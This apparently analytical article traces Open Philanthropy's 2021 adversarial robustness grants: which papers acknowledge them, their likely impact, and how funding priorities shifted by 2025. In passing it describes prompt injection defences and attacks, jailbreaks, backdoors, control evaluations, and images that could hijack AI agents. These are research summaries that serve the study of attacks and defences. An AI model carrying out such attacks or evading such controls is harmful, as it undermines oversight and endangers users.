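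For prompt injection, their title now looks too pessimistic. They note that the attacker's goal is often clear, since an agent either sends the forbidden email or doesn't. They also thought adversarial training was difficult because most injections were improvised and written by hand, but SecPO has since made it work against several attacks that were not used in training. Their case is stronger for harmful requests, where researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

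## How much of the research can be traced to the grants?

At least seven of the twelve grantees thanked Open Philanthropy in papers that appeared after their grants, so some of the research used its money. It is much harder to tell how much, because neither the funder nor any grantee seems to have published a report on what the 2021 grants paid for or an evaluation of what they achieved. One reason may be that some of the money was a gift, as Cihang Xie's papers describe it. Universities usually have to report much less to a donor than to the sponsor of a research contract.

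### Who thanks the funder?

The best public evidence is a paper's acknowledgements, which name who paid for the work. The table below covers twelve papers by seven grantees, from June 2021 to February 2024. Most, such as TRAK and StruQ, are described above. Two more, from Wieland Brendel's group, are about ways of explaining image classifiers: *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Shibani Santurkar co-wrote *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), on whether captions help a model learn from pictures. Xie's group followed its comparison of transformers and convolutional networks with *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022).

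| Grantee | Paper | First appeared | Names Open Philanthropy? | Other support named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | *TRAK* | March 2023 | Yes | US National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA, US Air Force |
| Wagner | Chen and colleagues (StruQ) | February 2024 | Yes | Eight others, listed below |
| Brendel | *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* | June 2021 | No | German research ministry, German Research Foundation, a Max Planck school, IARPA |
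| Brendel | Zimmermann and colleagues | June 2022 | No | German research ministry, German Research Foundation, a Max Planck school |
| Brendel | *Don't trust your eyes* | June 2023 | Yes | German research ministry, German Research Foundation, a Max Planck school, Vector Institute |
| Brendel | *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* | July 2023 | Yes | German research ministry, German Research Foundation |
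| Xie | Bai and colleagues | November 2021 | Yes | US Office of Naval Research, a Johns Hopkins institute |
| Xie | *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* | June 2022 | Yes | Google (computing) |
| Schmidt | Fang and colleagues | May 2022 | Yes | NSF |
| Tsipras | Garg and colleagues | August 2022 | Yes | NSF, US Department of Energy, a Stanford fellowship |
| Santurkar | *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* | July 2022 | Yes | NSF, a Stanford scholarship, Google Cloud credits |
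| Santurkar | *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* | March 2023 | Yes | Stanford |

Ten of the twelve papers name Open Philanthropy, but this sample doesn't show how often the grantees do so in general. It favoured papers that seemed likely to name the funder, and it included only one to four per grantee, a small part of what a laboratory publishes in three years. A fair estimate would require choosing papers by a fixed rule, such as including every paper a grantee published between 2021 and 2025, before reading the acknowledgements.

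The table lists nothing by Dawn Song, Matthias Hein, Zico Kolter, Robin Jia or Aditi Raghunathan, who together received $1,367,829, a quarter of the total. It therefore doesn't show whether the grants helped pay for Hein's robust CLIP encoder, Kolter's circuit breakers or Raghunathan's study of fine-tuning. It also leaves out the 2024 paper in which Xie's group set the ImageNet record.

### What does a thank-you prove?

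An acknowledgement shows that money reached an author. For Brendel and Aleksander Mądry, comparison with an older paper makes the link to the 2021 grants fairly convincing. In February 2020, a year before their grants, the two wrote *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) with Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini. The funding note lists each author's support separately and mentions Open Philanthropy only for Tramèr, presumably because of its earlier gift for his work at Stanford. By 2023, Open Philanthropy also appeared in the acknowledgements of both Brendel's and Mądry's papers.

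Brendel's grant probably dates from February 2021, but his first paper in the table that names the funder appeared 28 months later. He may have hired people slowly, or German money may already have been paying for his earlier projects. He may also have forgotten to name the funder in 2022.

Authors can easily forget to name a private donor. Government sponsors generally require authors to name them, and the note in *TRAK* also contains a standard disclaimer on behalf of the US Air Force. The note in Garg and colleagues lists funders for Dimitris Tsipras and two co-authors but none for Percy Liang, although Liang had his own Open Philanthropy grant from 2021. A search for Open Philanthropy's correct name would miss Brendel's two papers from 2023, which thank the "Open Philantropy Foundation".

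Even a clear acknowledgement rarely identifies the grant. Award numbers are given for NSF and the German Research Foundation, but none of the ten papers gives one for Open Philanthropy. Without a number, it is hard to tell which grant paid for the work when Open Philanthropy has supported the same people more than once. It supported Santurkar throughout the work on *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which is consistent with her 2021 grant, but two of her co-authors had a separate gift from Open Philanthropy.

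Xie's papers are similarly hard to match to a single grant. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* lists the second grant to his lab under January 2023. Both of his papers in the table first appeared before then, so the 2021 grant is the more likely match. But the acknowledgement in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* comes from a version dated March 2023, so it could refer to either grant, as could an acknowledgement in any later paper.

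### A paper with nine funders

StruQ, the defence against prompt injection from David Wagner's group, shows how little an acknowledgement reveals when many funders contributed. Chen and colleagues thank:

- NSF and the US Department of Homeland Security
- OpenAI, Google and IBM
- the C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute
- a cybersecurity centre that Berkeley runs with a Saudi research agency
- the Center for AI Safety, for the use of its computing cluster
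- Open Philanthropy

The note does not list how much each funder paid. There is no reason to think that the nine paid equal shares, which would put Open Philanthropy's at 11%. Its grant for Wagner's research was enough to support about two PhD students. That money could have covered most of the salaries behind a paper of this size, or only one student for a few months.

Even if we knew the share, we wouldn't know how much the grant mattered. Suppose Open Philanthropy paid for 10% of StruQ, and the money covered the salary of the student who had the main idea. Without the grant, there might have been no paper. Now suppose it paid for 60%, but Google would have paid for that part otherwise. The grant then made almost no difference to StruQ, though it may have freed Google's money for another project whose acknowledgement doesn't mention Open Philanthropy.

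Computing may have mattered as much to this research as salaries. The gradient attack that exposed StruQ's main weakness queries the model about 256,000 times per example and takes more than 100 times as many GPU hours as the hand-written attacks. If it ran on the Center for AI Safety's cluster, the free computer time contributed something that paying another student could not have.

StruQ also appeared in the month when Wagner's three-year grant probably ended. Unless Berkeley had money left over, the 2021 grant could have supported only the early work on his group's later defences, from SecAlign to SecPO.

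### Would the work have happened anyway?

The established laboratories would probably have done much of this research without the grants. *TRAK* lists the same DARPA contract and one of the same NSF awards that the 2020 paper lists for Mądry's part of the work. His group therefore had substantial public funding before Open Philanthropy's grant and kept it afterwards. The extra money may have let him support more students or start more projects, but the acknowledgements can't show which projects those were.

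Brendel's funding looks much the same. All four of his papers in the table name the same grant from the German Research Foundation and the research ministry's support for Tübingen's AI centre. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* says that Brendel and the project's leader conceived it as a continuation of their earlier work, and that the experiment relied heavily on an existing set-up. That earlier work very likely included their 2021 paper on feature visualizations, which doesn't name Open Philanthropy. So Open Philanthropy seems to have started funding a line of research that was already under way.

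The grants were more likely to make a difference to researchers without their own laboratories. Garg and colleagues name Open Philanthropy as Tsipras's funder, with partial support from NSF, and neither of Santurkar's papers names any other funder for her. Open Philanthropy apparently paid most or all of the cost of these two postdocs, which connects the grants to their work much more closely than being one name among nine would.

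Without the grants, Tsipras and Santurkar might have found other funding. One of Santurkar's co-authors was a postdoc on a fellowship from Stanford's AI laboratory, and with their publication records, Tsipras and Santurkar could probably have won something similar. They might then have had less freedom to choose their topics, or a supervisor with different plans for them.

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* is probably the paper in the table most clearly traceable to a grant. Its acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy's gift and two Google programmes that provide computing, so Open Philanthropy is the only named source of cash. Xie was also a new professor with fewer existing grants to draw on than Mądry. But universities give new professors start-up money, which authors seldom acknowledge, so even this paper might have gone ahead without the gift.

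### Did the money go to adversarial robustness?

Most of the grant descriptions specify adversarial robustness, but only two of the ten papers that name Open Philanthropy, StruQ and the comparison by Bai and colleagues, test how well models withstand attacks. The others deal with unfamiliar data, the influence of training examples, explanations of image classifiers, or how language models learn and what opinions they express.

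Of Brendel's papers in the table, the one by Zimmermann and colleagues on a test for weak evaluations best fits the purpose of his grant, but they don't thank Open Philanthropy in it. The two papers with thanks to Open Philanthropy are about interpreting neural networks.

The simplest explanation is that Open Philanthropy was backing people and let them change topics, which it probably should have done, given Catherine Olsson's doubts about small image changes. This doesn't mean that anyone misused the money, but it makes the grants harder to judge by their titles. Much of what the money supported would be missed by counting only papers on adversarial attacks, but other funders paid for a lot of these laboratories' work, so counting all of it would give Open Philanthropy too much credit.

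### Grantees who moved

The money went to universities, so grantees who changed jobs could not automatically take it with them. When a researcher leaves, the university can usually return the unspent money or ask the funder for permission to spend it on another researcher's work. Some funders also agree to send it to the new employer.

Raghunathan's grant is the only one with a public record of such a change. She left Berkeley for Carnegie Mellon, where Open Philanthropy later recommended a separate grant for her research. In July 2023, Open Philanthropy revised the amount of the Berkeley grant without publishing the original figure or a reason. The most likely explanation is that Berkeley had not spent all the money when she left, and Open Philanthropy cut the listed amount to what it had paid.

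The size of the cut, if there was one, is unknown. If her original grant matched those of the two Stanford postdocs, $330,792 over three years, then the revised $87,829 would be less than ten months of support, and about $243,000 would have gone unspent. But the original may have been a one-year award that needed only a small correction.

Tsipras and Santurkar apparently left for OpenAI before finishing their three years at Stanford. Santurkar's support lasted at least through the work on *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which appeared 19 months after her award. If spending was even and stopped when the paper appeared, about $156,000 of her grant would have remained, or less if she stayed longer.

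It is unclear what Stanford did with any leftover money. Open Philanthropy notes a revision to Raghunathan's grant but not to Tsipras's. Stanford may have kept the full amount and used it to pay other researchers, or Open Philanthropy may not have updated its description of the grant.

Of the researchers who moved, Mądry had the largest grant. He went on leave to OpenAI before the grant's term ended in early 2024, and Good Ventures still lists the full amount for MIT. His group kept publishing, so MIT could have kept using the grant for his students. It is unclear whether Ludwig Schmidt left the University of Washington before October 2024, when his grant was due to end. Each university's accounts would show whom the grant paid and until when. That would settle most of these questions about leftover money, but not whether another funder would have supported the research.

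## Did Open Philanthropy keep funding this work?

Open Philanthropy kept funding adversarial robustness after 2021, but it gave less money, mostly to new people. Only three of the twelve grantees are known to have received further grants, and by far the largest of those was for a different subject. By 2025 attacks and defences were at the top of the funder's list of interests, but its focus had shifted from classifiers that misread pictures to language models that pursue harmful aims.

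### Later grants to the twelve

According to Open Philanthropy, Aditi Raghunathan received $343,235 over three years for research on adversarial examples at Carnegie Mellon. That is about $114,000 a year, close to the usual rate in 2021. Some of it may have replaced money she left unspent at Berkeley, in which case her total support grew by less than $343,235. Cihang Xie received a second grant, $114,000 for two graduate students, two years into his first.

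Dawn Song received far more. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* lists a gift of $3,390,000 over three years, ten times her 2021 grant and 63% of what all twelve grantees received in 2021. Her team will test how well language models can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, whereas robustness research studies attacks on AI systems themselves. The gift came out of a call for better tests of what language models can do, so it was not a renewal of her earlier grant.

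Open Philanthropy also appears to have granted the University of Southern California about $512,000 in 2024, but it is unclear whether this was for Robin Jia. There is no known later grant to Mądry, Wagner, Hein, Brendel, Kolter, Tsipras, Santurkar or Schmidt, though one may exist under a colleague's name or an unrelated title. Mądry, Tsipras and Santurkar had gone to OpenAI, so there was less reason to renew their university grants.

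Zico Kolter got funding for similar work from another source. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a programme set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt is paying for his research on why attacks developed for one model also work on others.

### Grants to other researchers

In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 over three years for Chaowei Xiao at Arizona State University. Xiao later moved to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Good Ventures noted in March 2024 that the remaining $180,707 went there too. Arizona State had spent less than $20,000 in about a year and a half.

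Open Philanthropy recommended $575,000 for Matthias Bethge at Tübingen, repeating its 2021 phrase "as a means to improve AI safety". Bethge had developed the Boundary Attack with Wieland Brendel, and their grants were nearly the same size. Bethge's grant looks like a late addition to the 2021 grants. Open Philanthropy also recommended $170,000 for Xiangyu Zhang at Purdue University to make language models more robust against attacks.

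| Date | Researcher | University | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Adversarial examples |
| August 2022 | Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| January 2023 | Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| February 2023 | Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| – | Zhang | Purdue | $170,000 | Attacks on language models |
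| June 2025 | Song | UC Berkeley | $3,390,000 | Cyberattack benchmark |

The grant months for Raghunathan and Bethge are less certain than the others, which come from Good Ventures' list. Excluding Song's gift, the grants in the table add up to $1,402,235, about a quarter of the 2021 total.

Open Philanthropy also gave some later money through FAR.AI, the nonprofit that had doubted the value of more standard robustness research, which makes this funding harder to see. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, Open Philanthropy gave it $12 million to distribute to researchers whom experts had nominated. One recipient is Florian Tramèr, now at ETH Zurich, whom Open Philanthropy had praised years earlier but left out in 2021. His project covers prompt injection, poisoned training data, model theft, and checks on whether a model's answers are consistent. Another project is meant to protect safety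 training against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's rules.

### The 2021 call for proposals

Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy posted *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, a public call for research proposals, on 28 October 2021. This was the month of Ludwig Schmidt's grant, the last of the twelve. The call had four headings:

- measuring and forecasting risks
- better ways of using human feedback
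- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a network
- truthful and honest AI

None of them was adversarial robustness. Bergal wrote most of the call with Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the grants to Xie and Brendel.

In a draft of the call, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Beckstead and Bergal (2021) described failures they had in mind, such as that people might be unable to judge an AI system's work well enough to train it. Another was "competent misgeneralization", in which a system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them for the wrong purpose. A classifier that mistakes a dog for a truck has simply made an error, which is a different kind of failure. Robustness research could still have qualified as risk measurement, which included systems that go wrong outside their training data, but applicants would have had to make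 that connection themselves.

Beckstead and Bergal offered up to $1 million per project for at most two years. They required a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. Open Philanthropy should therefore know much more about what these grants achieved than the public knows about the twelve robustness grants. The draft also limited universities' overhead to 10% of direct costs, a limit that may have applied to the robustness grants too.

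The call led to $14,459,002 in grants in April 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. That is 2.7 times the total for the twelve robustness grants. Open Philanthropy had raised the figure to $15,700,072 by March 2024. It named 23 recipients, including eight for truthful and honest AI and seven for human feedback, but none of the twelve robustness grantees. We don't know how many of those twelve applied.

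### The 2025 call for proposals

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months. It listed 21 research areas in five groups, with adversarial machine learning first. Four of the eight areas it marked as favourites were in that group: jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour, control evaluations, backdoors, and alternatives to adversarial training. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the AI itself were trying to get around them. A backdoor is bad behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only on certain inputs.

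Much of the robustness research of 2021 would nevertheless have been a poor fit. In its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy asked for "competent violations", cases in which a language model works effectively towards a goal its developers had tried to forbid. It excluded inputs that merely confuse a model, because it expected such failures to disappear as models become more capable. FAR.AI's experiments with KataGo are evidence against that expectation.

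The funder also preferred safety to security, in that it cared more about inputs that cause misbehaviour by accident than about attacks by people who want a model to misbehave. It was more interested in rules that developers train into a model than in rules given in the prompt, which it associated with research on prompt injection. David Wagner's group would therefore have had to explain why its defences belonged near the top of the list.

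Open Philanthropy wrote that adversarial training, the method behind most of the progress on images, "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities" in language models. It wanted methods that don't require a search for harmful prompts, since a thorough search may become impossible. Its three promising examples included circuit breakers, which Kolter had helped develop, and a method that trains a model to reason about its developer's rules before it answers.

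The third, latent adversarial training, moves the attack inside the network. If h stands for the network's internal values on a given input, the method resembles

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, h_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

This is Mądry and colleagues' formula, with internal values in place of pixels and y standing for the behaviour the developer wants. ε is harder to choose here. If it is too large, the attacker finds internal states that no real prompt could produce, and if it is too small, the attacker may miss the states that lead to rare, serious misbehaviour. Open Philanthropy suggested allowing larger changes in directions where the internal values normally vary more, instead of setting the same limit in every direction.

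Results from SecPO, by Wagner's group, suggest that the funder was too negative about adversarial training, at least for prompt injection. Adversarial training may still work poorly on the problem that most concerned the funder, which differs from prompt injection. Attacks by Nasr and colleagues suggest that the funder was too hopeful about circuit breakers. Neither study had appeared when the call closed in April 2025.

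At least two later grants match topics on the 2025 list. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* records $584,108 over two years for Virginia Smith and Steven Wu, who are trying to remove specific knowledge from models so that nobody can recover it. A team at the University of Waterloo received $58,100 for research on hard-to-detect backdoors.

### Why did the funding change?

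All three people who investigated the 2021 robustness grants left Open Philanthropy that year. Daniel Dewey, the first to leave, had investigated the April award in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*. By May, Open Philanthropy had recommended a $175,000 grant for Dewey, as its former program officer, to write about alignment research. Beckstead investigated that grant, and the description of Dewey's second Open Philanthropy grant gives its date.

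It is less clear which month Catherine Olsson left. Open Philanthropy names her as the investigator of Dimitris Tsipras's August grant, but she could have finished that work well before the award. Beckstead probably left near the end of the year, after working on the October call. According to his *About Me* page, he later became chief executive of the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

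For about a year nobody was in overall charge of technical AI safety grants. From late 2022 one person did most of the work, and a second joined only in autumn 2023. Peter Favaloro, who joined later, wrote before the 2025 call that a lack of staff had left technical grantmaking "too bottlenecked" for the past year or two. Most of the 2021 robustness grants ended in 2024, so renewals would have come up when few people were available to consider them. A staff shortage especially affects small grants to professors, because someone has to understand the research behind each one.

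Staff shortages are only part of the explanation. The 2021 call, which Beckstead co-wrote before he left, had no heading for robustness. Open Philanthropy also kept making robustness grants for more than a year after the departures. Its spending on technical AI safety rose to about $25 million in 2022, so money wasn't the main constraint. Favaloro added that when staff looked for good projects they had missed, they found surprisingly few that were ready to fund.

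Xie's second grant and Bethge's grant, from January and February 2023, may have replaced money the researchers had expected from FTX's Future Fund. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy spent the following months helping researchers, mostly academics, who had lost such funding. If the two grants were replacements, they are weak evidence of whether Open Philanthropy still considered robustness a priority. This is speculation based on the dates, as neither grant description mentions FTX.

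The documents show a change of views in 2025 but not in 2021. The 2025 guide gives reasons to avoid ordinary adversarial training and uninteresting mistakes. The earlier call gives no reason for leaving out robustness. Open Philanthropy had just made twelve grants for the subject and may simply have wanted proposals on others. Settled doubts may not have been the reason the staff returned to robustness in 2025. In late 2023 they were still asking what the best case was for research on attacks and defences.

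The underlying concern also changed less than the headings suggest. The fellowship staff had worried most about systems that learn the wrong objective, and "competent misgeneralization" in 2021 and "competent violations" in 2025 are both versions of that worry. By 2025 researchers could study the problem more directly, because a language model that uses tools can take many steps towards a goal, including one its developers have forbidden. Image classifiers don't carry out plans, so their errors could only stand in for the problem.

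The rise of language models, which began before ChatGPT, therefore probably explains most of the change in subject. In 2021 Beckstead and Bergal expected some applicants to work with large language models and offered to pay for access to OpenAI's models. By July 2024 Open Philanthropy was also paying for tests of dangerous abilities, including $2,937,000 for a cyberattack benchmark led by Percy Liang, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*.

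But the shift to language models doesn't explain who received the money, because several of the 2021 grantees also moved to that subject. Kolter is the clearest case. Open Philanthropy held up his group's work as an example for others, but it has no known later grant to him. Staff familiarity may partly explain the choice of grantees. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 2025 list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and none of the original investigators still worked there by then.

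### Since the change of name

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still funds research on altered images. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems* describes a grant to Adel Bibi and Philip Torr that runs until June 2027. They study whether an ordinary-looking picture on a website could take control of an AI agent that views it. Such attacks currently work poorly against companies' private models, because attackers have to develop them on other models. The Oxford team wants to find out whether better attacks would work on private models too. Much of the money will pay for access to the leading models.

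This is the closest known successor to the 2021 grants, and it is security research, so the preference for safety stated in 2025 was evidently not a strict rule. Another group, UCLA Sec Lab, thanks the funder for supporting its work on trustworthy agents but does not give the amount (*Thanks, Coefficient Giving, for supporting our research on trustworthy Agents!*).

No 2026 call for technical AI safety research is known. Coefficient Giving issued a *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline of 25 January. Another call offered $10–30 million for work on how AI affects global health and wellbeing, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). A further technical call may follow, since MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for research fellows, lists writing part of a future call as a possible project.
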